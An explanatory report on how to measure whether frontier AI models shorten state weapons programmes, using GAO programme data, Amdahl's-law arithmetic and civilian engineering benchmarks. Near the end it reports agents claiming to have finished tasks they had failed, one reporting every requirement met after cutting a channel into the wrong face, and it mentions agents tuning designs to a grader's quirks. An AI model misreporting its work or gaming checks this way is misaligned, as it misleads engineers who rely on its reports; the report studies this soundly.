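# Measuring whether frontier AI models speed up state weapons research and development

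## What it means for a model to speed up weapons development

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. It can write software, solve engineering problems and work through long technical documents. Governments and AI companies test frontier models for dangerous abilities, mostly those related to cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They do much less to test whether models can help with a defence ministry's everyday work of getting missiles, drones and radars designed, tested and into service. A good enough model might help a state do this work in half the time, which would give it a real military advantage. Researchers have little direct evidence on whether models speed up this work, or by how much.

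### From requirement to production

A weapons programme usually starts with a requirement, a statement by military staff of what the new weapon has to do. Engineers work out a concept that could meet it, then turn the concept into a detailed design, with drawings, materials, parts and code. They simulate the design, build prototypes and test them in laboratories and then on ranges. Officials certify that the weapon is safe and meets the requirement, and then a factory starts production.

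The US Army's Precision Strike Missile (PrSM), covered in the US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), is an ordinary example of weapons development. The Army wanted a ballistic missile that could hit targets from 70 to more than 400 kilometres away, work with its existing launchers, and fit two to a container where the old missile fitted one. The programme has a detailed computer model of the missile, but new test data do not flow into it automatically. The programme ran eleven flight tests before entering the production phase in July 2025. Failures followed in the first phase of initial operational testing, and the decision to build at full rate slipped by six months.

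In real programmes, the stages overlap. The Army began fielding early PrSM missiles in September 2023, nearly two years before the production phase formally opened. It plans four successive versions, and the second wasn't due to start development until 2026. GAO warns that programmes that design and produce at the same time run a higher risk of delay.

GAO measures a programme's length by its cycle time, the number of months from programme start to initial operational capability, when the forces can first use the weapon. The average for the costliest US programmes is now over 12 years, and GAO expects it to rise because several programmes have missed interim milestones without reporting a later delivery date. But a shorter cycle time does not always mean faster work. The Navy planned to have a new version of its MK 54 lightweight torpedo ready in March 2033. It now aims for a first capability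 by early 2031, but only because it split the project in two and postponed the new propulsion system, so it would be wrong to credit a tool with those two years. A speed-up factor, the time needed without AI divided by the time needed with it, is only meaningful when both times are for the same result.

Engineers rate the maturity of individual technologies on a nine-step scale of Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs). In GAO's *Technology Readiness Levels*, level 1 is preliminary research on a basic concept, laboratory demonstration comes at around level 4, and level 9 is a technology that has worked inside a finished product in its intended environment. The table below pairs the stages with TRLs, using the descriptions in the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*. The pairing is loose and assumes that the technologies mature along with the weapon.

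| Stage | What happens | Rough TRL of the main technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Military staff state what the weapon must do | Varies: some technologies may already be in service |
| Concept | Engineers choose an approach | 2–3: concept formulated, critical function shown |
| Detailed design | Engineers fix parts, materials and code | 4: components work in a laboratory |
| Simulation | Engineers run the design on computers and correct it | 4–5: validation at laboratory scale |
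| Prototype | Workshops build early versions | 6: prototype works in a relevant environment |
| Testing | Crews fire or fly the weapon on ranges | 7–8: full-scale prototype, then completed system |
| Certification | Officials judge safety and performance | 8 |
| Production | Factories build it and units receive it | 9: system in operation |

GAO would prefer technologies to mature before development of the weapon begins. Of 40 programmes that entered a US fast-track route meant to last five years, 18 had immature technologies when they entered.

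A researcher could measure acceleration by timing how long a technology takes to move from one technology readiness level (TRL) to the next, without waiting 12 years for a missile to enter service. GAO has found that moving up a single level can take several years, and that progress gets harder near the top of the scale. But TRLs depend on judgement, and assessors can disagree. On the Army's project to replace the Stinger, a short-range anti-aircraft missile, the programme office rated some critical technologies as less mature than the contractors had, and officials thought the contractors might have interpreted the definitions more generously. An error of one level could hide several years of progress or show several years of progress that never happened.

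### Capability, uplift and acceleration

People often confuse three claims about AI and weapons: that a model can do an engineering task (capability), that people achieve more with the model than they would without it (uplift), and that a whole programme, from requirement to fielded system, finishes sooner (programme acceleration). Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The clearest recent evidence on capability comes from Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), in which models wrote guidance, navigation and control (GNC) software for a small drone in a simulator. GNC software works out a vehicle's position, route and steering. The strongest models produced working code for every task, but it was reliable only at the easier and middle difficulty settings. The researchers say that they did not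 measure uplift and that nothing replaces hardware testing for anything that must work on a battlefield.

Uplift depends on what would have happened without the model. A team that already has well-tested guidance code may gain almost nothing from a model that can write a passable version from scratch. But a test can understate uplift, because a model that fails alone could still be a useful assistant. Anthropic's models worked alone, with no internet access and nobody reading the flight data closely, and its researchers think a human partner could have fixed many of the mistakes that held the weaker models back.

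A model can be capable, and even provide uplift, without accelerating a weapons programme, as PrSM illustrates. Suppose a model could write all of the missile's software in an afternoon, as well as the present code is written. Software accounts for 1.76% of the programme's acquisition cost, according to GAO, and the latest six-month delay came from failures in operational testing. If testing sets the delivery date, the Army would get the missile no sooner. Project managers would say that the software is off the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets a project's total length.

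One weakness of this example is that a share of cost is a poor guide to a share of time. Software makes up an even smaller part of the cost of the MQ-25, a Navy refuelling drone (1.17%), but the integration of its ground-station software ran late and pushed costs up. GAO also does not give the cause of PrSM's test failures. If faulty code caused them, a model that caught the faults beforehand could have saved most of the six months, even if it wrote none of the software. It is therefore more useful to ask what a programme's engineers were waiting for, and whether a model could have provided it.

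A model that speeds up technical work often could not prevent delays elsewhere in a weapons programme. The torpedo programme expects a gap of several years between finishing the hardware design and showing that the weapon works in realistic conditions, and difficulty getting a submarine to use as a target could lengthen that gap. The Stinger replacement programme lost three months on one contractor's demonstration because the Army received less money than it had requested.

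### Why tests built for novices fit states badly

Most existing tests of dangerous capability measure whether a model could help a person or small group build a weapon they could not build today. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes one such study. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. Yet a trial with 153 participants doing laboratory work found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether people completed the several stages of the task. Both studies test whether beginners can meet a set standard, and they show that better written plans do not necessarily lead to finished work.

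A state with a missile industry can already build missiles, since it has experts, money, test ranges and probably a missile or two in service. For such a state, a model's effect should be measured by how many months it saves or how much it improves the weapon. A programme may well use the model to deliver a more accurate missile on the original date, and a test that measured only time would miss that improvement.

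AI companies have distinguished, at least on paper, between helping novices and speeding up state programmes. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, parts of which appear in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), had one threshold for models that significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher threshold covered models that substantially strengthen the programmes of moderately resourced states, and "substantially accelerating existing processes" was one way a model could reach it. However, Anthropic's test for the higher threshold was whether a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists could come close to a world-class state bioweapons team. This still tests whether a model can make up for missing expertise, and it doesn't measure how much time a competent team would save.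 Neither threshold covered conventional weapons. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

CSIS offers a better starting point, proposing that a test measure how much closer a capability moves a particular actor to a specified outcome. The essay describes the point at which the outcome becomes feasible as a gate, which each actor climbs a ladder to reach. A state starts with many rungs in place, such as expertise, facilities, materials and legal authority, and a model may add a few of the missing ones. An evaluator would therefore have to name the outcome, the actor and what it already has, the bottleneck that the model weakens, and the human work and physical constraints that remain. For a missile programme, the outcome might be a new missile of a given range, the actor a ministry with a working rocket industry, the bottleneck a shortage of guidance engineers, and the remaining constraint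 a limited number of days on the test range, which no model can increase. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each achieve with and without a model.

The idea of a barrier that AI helps an actor cross still fits novices better than states, because an established missile power will succeed anyway and the open question is when. CSIS partly accounts for this by counting a large gain in speed as a significant danger even when nobody new can reach the outcome. States also start from different levels of capability. Anthropic expects models to help most in states that are short of engineers or analysts, though shortages of materials will still limit many of them. A result for one country's engineers may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

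### Why anyone wants to know

Defence planners want warning if a rival is about to field a weapon years earlier than expected, and arms-control negotiators need to estimate how long a limit on today's weapons will remain useful. Procurement officials want to know whether using models will get them their own weapons sooner. The same ministry sometimes treats faster development as a risk in a rival's programmes and a goal in its own.

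In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), writing from Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, argue that defence planning relies on a country's weapons programmes keeping pace with the scientific progress open to its adversaries. These programmes are slow. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should end in 2031, the class will serve until late in the century, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. If AI speeds up adversaries' scientific progress but not these programmes, a rival might find a way round the weapons faster than their owners can adapt them. The three propose keeping a wide range of other weapons ready through constant innovation, but concede that this could invite a destabilising arms race.

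Their evidence that the scientific clock is speeding up is weaker than their argument needs. One of their main examples is a weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation. That model is a specialised system, not a frontier model, and its speedup is in one kind of computation, which could shorten the simulation stage but not physical testing. They also write that, to the best of their knowledge, AI has not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine US military superiority.

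*AI and International Security* (2026), by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, takes the argument further. (Jason Pruet worked on both papers, so they are not independent.) As a thought experiment, not a forecast, it supposes that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, and submarines meant to stay hidden until late in the century could be easy to find before the last of them had sailed. The paper argues that the danger exists even if the speed-up never happens, because a government that fears its opponent is about to gain a decisive lead has a reason to strike first. It also reports that there are "very few measurements" of AI's effect on science, and the expert views it quotes range from 250 years of progress in chemistry in 25 years to a warning that AI might slow science down.

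GAO complained in June 2026 that every month of delay leaves forces relying for longer on ageing, less capable equipment. The goal of the Pentagon's November 2025 acquisition strategy is to field technology faster than adversaries can, so officials who work to it would welcome a proven speed-up. They need a sound measurement as much as people who fear a speed-up do, at least to avoid paying for tools that save time in the wrong part of the process.

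The available evidence is of several kinds, and they bear on different claims:

- Task benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with automatic or expert scoring, measure capability. Most cover general engineering, and Anthropic's drone tests come much closer to weapons work.
- Controlled experiments measure uplift, by assigning working experts or their tasks by chance to go with or without AI.
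- Organisations' records of their own research can show changes in output or working time over months of real use, but usually without a comparison group.
- Histories of past weapons programmes show how long the work took before these models existed and what held it up. Any claim of programme acceleration needs that baseline.
- Observations of weapons developers using AI models show that some of them find the models worth the trouble, which is a long way from knowing how much time they save.

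## How faster tasks add up to a faster programme

With a model's help, an engineer might write a piece of guidance code in a day instead of two weeks, but the ministry that ordered the missile wants to know when it will be delivered. Estimating the delivery date from the engineer's time saving takes simple arithmetic and several assumptions about how the programme runs. Most disagreement is about the assumptions, above all whether good engineers with good simulations can do without some physical tests.

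The speed-up factor is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A factor of 1 means the AI made no difference, and a factor below 1 means it slowed the work down. Increasing a factor that is already large saves little more time. A job that takes 100 days without AI takes 10 days at a factor of 10 and 5 days at a factor of 20.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer has limited value, because some of its work has to happen in sequence. The same reasoning applies to any job if AI speeds up only part of it.

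Suppose a job takes time T, and AI speeds up a fraction f of it by a factor of s. The rest of the job still takes (1 − f)T, and the faster part now takes fT/s. Dividing the old time by the new time, T cancels out and leaves the speed-up of the whole job:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

However large s becomes, the rest of the work takes as long as before, so S can never exceed 1/(1 − f). In an example from *Between Spark and Silicon*, an essay on chip design (Wang, 2026), AI makes one stage 20 times faster. If that stage took a fifth of the total time, the whole job goes only 1.235 times faster. If the stage took no time, the figure would be 1.25. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, has reported speed-ups of up to 50 times in one part of the design process, and Wang warns against assuming that such figures mean an equal cut in the time to deliver a chip.

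The formula extends to several stages. Each stage adds its share of the original time, divided by its own speed-up factor, to the bottom of the fraction.

A hypothetical missile programme has five stages, one after another: 12 months for requirements, 36 for design, 24 for software, 36 for testing and 12 for certification, or 120 months in total. (Real programmes vary widely in length.) If AI makes design three times faster and software four times faster, design takes 12 months and software 6. The other stages still take 60, so the programme takes 78 months, about 1.54 times as fast as before. Even if design and software took no time, the programme would take 60 months, so speeding up these two stages can at most double its overall speed.

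The programme's overall speedup is the harmonic mean of the stage factors, weighted by time, so the slow stages have the most influence on it. An ordinary weighted average overstates the speedup. With factors of 3 for design, 4 for software and 1 for everything else, it gives 2.2, which is more than the programme could achieve even if design and software were instant.

### The critical path

Few ministries would wait for the design to be finished before starting on software. Suppose instead that software and design start together, and that testing has to wait for both. The programme then has two chains of dependent work. Requirements, design, testing and certification take 96 months, while requirements, software, testing and certification take 84. The programme lasts as long as its longest chain, called the critical path, so it takes 96 months. Software could take up to 12 months longer without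 delaying the programme.

Making software four times faster now saves no time, because the programmers finish 30 months before the designers. Making design three times faster saves 12 months instead of 24, because the software then finishes last. Speeding up both shortens the programme to 72 months, making it 1.33 times faster. Doubling the speed of the software work would be enough for this, since the programmers would then finish at the same time as the designers.

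Overlapping the work can also make AI's effect look larger than it is when real programmes are compared. A ministry might go from a 120-month sequential programme without AI to a 72-month overlapping programme with it, and report a speed-up factor of 1.67. But half of the 48 months saved came from reorganising the work. Those months would count towards AI's effect only if the ministry could not have reorganised without it, for example because engineers needed AI to rewrite the code quickly each time the design changed.

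Finishing the software faster can still shorten the programme on average if nobody knows in advance how long the software will take. Suppose it takes 16 months in three programmes out of four and 48 months in the fourth, which is still 24 on average. The fourth programme then takes 108 months, including a 12-month delay that finishing the software four times as fast would remove. The average saving is 3 months per programme. Wang recommends that evaluators record the dates of each task and which tasks depended on which, because adding up the time spent on separate tasks cannot show who was waiting for whom.

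### Shortening the other stages

Both versions of the example leave testing, requirements and certification as they were. This is the weakest assumption in the calculation.

Testing matters most, since it takes 36 months and every chain of tasks includes it. If better simulation let the programme drop a third of its physical testing, it would save 12 months in either version. But Wang points out that a passing simulation covers only the cases that somebody ran, while a device test covers particular hardware under particular conditions. The programme must also check the simulation against real flights before officials will rely on it. A country that has flown many similar missiles can probably replace more tests than one building its first.

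AI could also shorten testing without removing any flights, because engineers spend part of the testing stage working out why something failed and fixing it. If diagnosis and repair take 12 of the 36 months, and AI makes that work three times faster, testing falls to 28 months.

Changes to a design also force engineers to repeat tests. Wang illustrates this with an invented job of 100 time units: 20 to make a change, 10 to review it and 70 to check that everything still works. Making the change 20 times faster cuts the total to 81. If the team can also show that three-quarters of its earlier checks still hold, the total falls to 32.5, including 4 units for the extra record-keeping. But if the change affects everything, the team has to redo all the checks, and the total is 85 because the record-keeping still takes 4 units. A missile programme faces the same problem. A new display in the launch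 vehicle might leave the flight tests valid, while a heavier warhead probably would not.

Faster paperwork could also shorten the programme. Requirements and certification take 24 months in the example, and much of that goes on drafting, consultation and review. If AI cut both stages by a quarter, the programme would finish 6 months sooner. In the overlapping version, making the software team four times faster saved no time. The gain from faster paperwork depends on the reviewers, though. If a committee meets twice a year, a document that arrives a month early will wait for the next meeting.

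The table applies these changes to both versions of the programme. Each cell gives the length in months, with the speed-up factor in brackets.

| Change | Stages in sequence | Software alongside design |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 120 (1.00) | 96 (1.00) |
| Software 4 times faster | 102 (1.18) | 96 (1.00) |
| Design 3 times faster | 96 (1.25) | 84 (1.14) |
| Both | 78 (1.54) | 72 (1.33) |
| Both, and a third less testing | 66 (1.82) | 60 (1.60) |
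| Both, and a quarter off requirements and certification | 72 (1.67) | 66 (1.45) |
| All of these | 60 (2.00) | 54 (1.78) |
| Instant design and software, nothing else | 60 (2.00) | 60 (1.60) |

In the sequential programme, modest savings in testing and paperwork, combined with the faster design and software, shorten the schedule as much as making design and software instant would. In the overlapping programme, they shorten it by more than instant design and software would.

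### How far thinking can replace experiments

Could a weapons programme drop some of its testing if AI lowered the cost of thinking? Economists ask a similar question about research in general, which needs both thinking and experiments. They call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if neither is much use without the other. The elasticity of substitution measures this. Inputs are complements when it is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At zero, a team needs them in fixed proportions.

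The elasticity makes a large difference. Suppose thinking and experiments count equally, and AI gives a team ten times as much thinking with the same number of experiments. In the standard economic formula, the team's research output does not rise if the elasticity is zero. It rises to 2.4 times its original level at an elasticity of 0.7, and to 4.6 times at 2.58.

The figure of 2.58 comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, a study of research at four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. These companies run their experiments on computers, so they need computing power as missile developers need test ranges. Whitfill and Wu measured how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They got 2.58 when they counted all research computing, which would mean that thinking could largely replace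 experiments. They got −0.10 when they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Their theory does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that thinking could not replace experiments at all.

The study had only 27 data points and had to assume that research computing was always a third of the computing used for training. It leaves open which version is right. A weapons programme raises the same question of what to count. Computation can replace many hours of wind tunnel testing, but full-scale flights are harder to replace.

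Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call these findings inconclusive. They ask whether AI could speed up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, which depends largely on whether experiments hold the work back. In line with Amdahl's point, they also warn that research output tends to rise less than the uplift on people's own tasks would suggest, because people's work is only part of what research requires. In a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, two of the paper's authors add that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI, which knows of no good estimate for AI research either. The 0.7 above is a comparison figure from the same article,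 for labour and capital in American manufacturing.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats a field as a set of tasks, some for people and some for machines, and asks how fast the field would advance on a fixed budget. Suppose machines take a third of the spending, roughly the share of American research budgets that does not go on wages. If the machines became infinitely good at their present tasks, Amdahl's law would give a speedup of 1.5 times. Jones gets 2.25 times, because managers would move the freed third of the budget to the remaining tasks and gain another factor of 1.5. If AI could take on only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need physical equipment such as telescopes or particle accelerators, the maximum speedup would be 1.44 times.

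A weapons programme would get the extra gain only if it could save time by spending more money, for instance on a second range or more test missiles. If the country has only one suitable range and it is already fully booked, Amdahl's law alone is the better guide.

Jones's ceilings rise steeply once AI takes over people's tasks as well. An infinitely productive AI that took over a quarter of them would raise the ceiling to a factor of 4, and one that took over nine-tenths would raise it to 225. So the share of tasks that AI can do matters more than how well it does them. He expects only modest speed-ups in fields where experiments are a large share of the tasks, such as drug development. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, makes a similar distinction. AI can repeat nearly every stage of software development thousands of times without any physical step, but drugs and chips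 need physical tests.

Missiles seem to belong with the drugs and chips. Jones suggests asking how sensitive the result is to mistakes, and names rocket design as a case where one error can ruin the whole. In that kind of work, doing most tasks very well does not make up for doing one badly, so physical testing will probably remain a bottleneck. But none of these economists measured a weapons programme, and Jones's typical figure for the strength of bottlenecks comes from a study of how people combine in research teams, not of how machines and experiments combine.

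### Time, performance and cost

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays the same. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people can use extra computing power to do more work in the same time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies his point to AI agents, and the point also applies to weapons. The designers in the example could finish in 12 months, or they could use the original 36 months to complete three rounds of design and pick the best. In the second case, the missile would arrive on the original date, perhaps with a longer range, and the speed-up factor would be 1.

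More rounds of design also have limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that parallel research efforts partly duplicate one another, so doubling the effort less than doubles the progress. Extra designs also need testing. Suppose a test range can handle ten flights a year, each design needs four, and engineers send it two designs a year. The range is then 80 per cent busy. If AI triples the number of designs, they need 24 flights a year and the queue grows without end, unless engineers discard two in every three before testing. They would have to choose using simulations, so it would again matter how far the simulations can be trusted.

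Faster work can also be lower in quality. If the AI-assisted software reached the test range with more faults, and testing took 9 months longer as a result, the sequential programme would take 87 months instead of 78. With the same delay, the overlapping programme would take 105 months if AI had sped up only the software. The programme would then take longer than it would without AI, even though the programmers finished early.

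Cost can also change independently of schedule and performance. A ministry could design the same missile by the same date with a third of the designers. It could also spend heavily on models and computing to finish slightly sooner, which might be worth it in wartime and wasteful otherwise. An evaluator therefore has to measure months saved, performance gained and money saved separately. The cleanest experiment holds two of them fixed and measures the third. In most real programmes all three will change at once, and it is better to report them side by side than to combine them in a single score. Wang proposes timing a change from the request until a responsible reviewer accepts it, and reporting that time with the human effort, the costs and the defects that turn up later.

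### What an evaluator would have to measure

Speed-up factors for individual tasks are the natural place to start, and controlled experiments with working experts can supply some of them. Jones advises evaluators to begin with the result they care about, list the tasks that lead to it, and compare people and AI on each one. He also warns that when a model is scored by the percentage of questions it gets right, a strong result on one question makes up for a failure on another. This is acceptable in an exam, but in a rocket a part that works well can't make up for one that fails.

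An evaluator would also need to know each stage's share of the total time and how the stages depend on each other. Records of past programmes can supply the shares, but the dependencies need more detailed records. A project schedule shows the planned dependencies, while dated records of when each team started, finished and waited show what happened.

The rate at which simulation and analysis can replace physical tests is the hardest quantity to estimate, and it may matter more than a precise task factor. In the sequential example with faster design and software, raising the design factor from 3 to 6 would save another 6 months, while dropping a third of the testing would save 12. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring substitution in AI research by randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and computing, though they acknowledge this would be expensive. Their cheaper alternative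 is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

The same survey would work for missiles. An evaluator could ask programme managers how much sooner they would finish if only their engineers were doubled, if only their time on the test range were doubled, and if both were. If doubling the engineers alone saved almost nothing but doubling both saved years, the two would be close complements, and a model that only added engineering effort would save little time. The managers might guess badly, but their estimates would at least be about missiles, whereas those available now come from AI companies and factories.

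## Benchmarks of general engineering work

Task benchmarks are the easiest evidence to collect on what a model can do in engineering. Researchers have built many, mostly from civilian work on things such as machine parts, circuits, wings and hobby rockets. Much of the desk work in a weapons programme needs the same skills, and the newest models score well on some of it. But the benchmarks measure the quality of the work and seldom record how long an engineer would have taken to do it, so they can't give a speed-up factor by themselves.

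### How an engineering benchmark works

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces EngDesign, a typical benchmark with 101 tasks in nine fields, including control systems, structures, robotics and chip design. The model receives a brief that sets out the goals and limits, and returns a design. A program tests the design in a simulator or with another automatic check, and the design earns up to 100 points against a list of criteria. Every task has a reference design that meets all the requirements, which shows that the task can be solved.

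In many newer benchmarks the model also has tools. It can write code, use engineering software, run calculations and revise the design for hours before submitting it. Developers call a model that works this way an agent.

A simulator is a better test than multiple-choice questions because most design problems have no single right answer. For example, infinitely many controllers could keep a tank of liquid at a set temperature. A question with four options would test whether the model recognises a good controller, and a guess would be right a quarter of the time. A simulator can run whatever controller the model produces and measure how fast the temperature settles. It also allows partial credit, so a stable controller that misses some targets might earn 20 points out of 100.

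OpenAI's o3, the best model Guo and colleagues tested, met every requirement in 34 per cent of trials. No model completed any of the analogue chip tasks. These 2025 models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly useful as a historical record.

An agent that can run the simulator used to grade it can tune its design to that simulator's quirks. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by hiding the final test conditions. It has 26 tasks, five in physical engineering. In one, the agent has up to eight hours to improve an electric aircraft, using a parts catalogue, some simulated bench tests and a few practice flights. A private simulator then flies the result 34 times in varied conditions. Fourteen models made eight attempts each, and only one of the 112 attempts reached the ceiling, the task designers' estimate of what current technology can achieve.

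On this benchmark, the starting design scores 0 and the ceiling is 100. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6 across all 26 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 44.2. On the five physical tasks, Astra scored 57.3 and Fable 5.2 scored higher. Finished work scored about 18 points lower on the hidden conditions than on the examples the agents could see, and the models overestimated their own hidden scores by 21 points on average. An engineer who relied on those forecasts would take many designs to the test range too early.

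### Rockets, wings and satellites

*LLMs for Engineering* (Simonds, 2025) tested models on designing hobby rockets of the kind university teams fly in competitions. One task was to reach a target altitude, and the other was to land near a target. Each model chose parts and dimensions, received the results of a simulated flight, and tried again. For comparison, one person with several years' experience of student competitions had ten attempts with the same interface.

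On the altitude task, the models tended to make better first designs than the human, who scored 44 points on the first attempt, compared with 63 for Claude 3.7. But the human improved faster and peaked at 76.57 on the fifth attempt, while Claude 3.7 fell just short of that score in 30 attempts. The human led by much more on the landing task, scoring 91.6 against 71.8 for the best general model. Simonds then trained a much smaller model on the simulator's feedback, and it beat the human on both tasks after about 3,000 simulated flights. The general models in this test are now old, and newer ones might match or beat the human.

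Professionals would rarely design by trial and error alone, because optimisation software has existed for decades, so a fairer test compares the model with that software. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for wings that fly close to the speed of sound. Each method could make thousands of rough one-second estimates but only 32 full aerodynamic simulations, which averaged about 30 processor-core hours each. An agent running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, found wings about as good as those from the strongest conventional optimisers. The comparison was not quite even, because most of the optimisers started with 62 earlier results that the agent did not have, and total computing differed between methods.

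In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), an agent outperformed Tosca, an industrial optimiser, at redesigning a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. The agent cut the strain by a third within a budget of fifteen simulations and for $19 of model use. Tosca cut it by a tenth from the same starting point and then stopped improving. On a simpler problem with fewer dimensions to adjust, a good conventional optimiser caught up with the agents. How much a model helps a missile designer will likewise depend on the software the designer already uses.

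*AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with specialised planning software for space missions. It has 116 cases across seven types of task, such as scheduling satellite photographs and designing a relay network. Five agent systems were tested on 35 of the cases, with two hours for each run. Two systems, one running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the other Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, produced valid plans for all 35. The best agent beat the specialised software on four of the seven task types, by between 1 and 8 points out of 100. On stereo imaging, in which satellites photograph a place from different angles, the best agent scored 69 and the software scored 96. Kimi K2.6's plans for that task were valid but scored only 0.25.

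### Drawings, analysis and control

Models have improved fastest at using computer-aided design (CAD) software, in which engineers define the exact shape of a part. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) includes a test of rebuilding parts from engineering drawings. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 85 per cent on it, 22 percentage points higher than its predecessor, Opus 5.

Progress in engineering analysis is harder to judge. Engineers use finite element analysis to calculate things like stress and heat flow by dividing a part into many small pieces. *FEABench* (2025) tested whether models could solve these problems by operating COMSOL, a commercial analysis program. The best method produced commands that COMSOL could execute 88 per cent of the time. The share of problems solved correctly could be much lower, because COMSOL will also run a simulation that puts the wrong load on a part.

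For control systems, *SimuVerity* (2026) tested AI agents on building models in Simulink, a program engineers use to simulate machines and their controllers. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max all scored between 33 and 36 on mechanical systems. Counting only the work that passed basic engineering checks raises GPT-5.5's score from 34 to 59, so it lost many of its points on Simulink models that an engineer could not have used.

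*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of software, with 1,301 tasks in 26 programs for mechanical design, analysis, manufacturing, buildings, electronics and graphics. The researchers ran seven models on 306 of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 out of 100. No model scored above 12.5 on manufacturing, which includes preparing instructions for machine tools.

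The agents did worst when a job had to pass through several programs, succeeding in only 6 of 168 runs. One agent lost the scale of a drawing when it moved the file between programs, and another entered a load as a pressure when the brief called for a force. Gao and colleagues repeated four of these tasks without prescribing the programs or the order of the steps. The agents had failed all 28 runs of the original versions, but succeeded in 13 of 28 runs of the new ones. A small team might be able to let an agent choose its own programs and steps, but a missile contractor usually can't because it exchanges files with dozens of suppliers.

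### Which stages have a benchmark

The table pairs the stages of a weapons programme with the benchmarks whose tasks come closest.

| Stage | Nearest benchmarks | Work they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | None | Weighing range against cost, weight and delivery date |
| Concept | Simonds's rocket tasks; relay network design in AstroAgentBench | Choosing between very different kinds of system |
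| Detailed design | EngDesign; WingBench; CAD tasks; OWE-Bench | Making the work of many teams fit together |
| Simulation | FEABench; SimuVerity | Checking the simulation against real tests |
| Prototype | Manufacturing tasks in EngiWorld | Building, assembling and repairing hardware |
| Testing | None | Planning tests and explaining failures |
| Certification | None | Gathering evidence that will satisfy officials |
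| Production | Manufacturing tasks in EngiWorld | Managing suppliers and quality |

No benchmark covers requirements, testing or certification, which took 60 months of the hypothetical 120-month programme. Failure analysis may be the worst gap, since failures in operational testing delayed the US Army's PrSM missile by six months. The aircraft task in OWE-Bench comes nearest to test planning, because the agent has to decide how to use a limited number of measurements and practice flights. But the score depends only on the finished aircraft, so an agent with a poor test plan would still score well if it got lucky with its design.

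Only partial proxies exist for integration, the work of making the parts function together. One is Gao and colleagues' multi-program tasks. Another is RocketAgent (He, Mao and colleagues, 2026), an agent that does preliminary design of combustion chambers for small liquid-fuelled rocket engines. The paper demonstrates it on one main worked case, all in simulation. After the agent failed to find a cooling design that met the limits, an engineer approved a change to the engine's operating conditions, and the agent revised the dependent parts of the design and continued. In three smaller tests, the system correctly marked old results as out of date after a change and blocked their reuse.

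This kind of rework slows real programmes, so an agent that handled it reliably could save more time than one that draws parts quickly. But one case can't establish reliability, and the engineers still made the important decisions.

### From a score to hours saved

Suppose a task takes an engineer H hours. With a model, the engineer spends c hours writing the brief and checking the result. The result is good with probability p, and otherwise the engineer discards it and does the task by hand. The average time is then c + (1 − p)H, and the speed-up factor is

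S = H / (c + (1 − p)H)

The model saves time only if c is less than pH. If a task takes an engineer 40 hours (H), the model gets it right 45 per cent of the time (p), and briefing and checking take 4 hours (c), the average time falls to 26 hours, a speedup factor of 1.54. If briefing and checking take 20 hours, the average rises to 42 hours and the model slows the engineer down. A model that succeeds 85 per cent of the time gives a factor of 4 with 4 hours of briefing and checking. With 20 hours, it gives 1.54, the same as the weaker model with 4 hours.

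A pass rate estimates p, but benchmarks rarely report H or c. Some scores don't estimate p either. The 54.6 for Fable 5.2 is an average distance from the starting design to the ceiling, and Cole and colleagues warn that their scores are not percentages of human capability.

Checking could well take a long time. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the agent reported that it had finished in 87 per cent of the failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 74 per cent of Opus 5's. One agent cut a channel into the wrong face of a part and reported meeting every requirement. The formula also assumes that the engineer catches every bad result. An error that reaches the test range would waste far more than the 40 hours.

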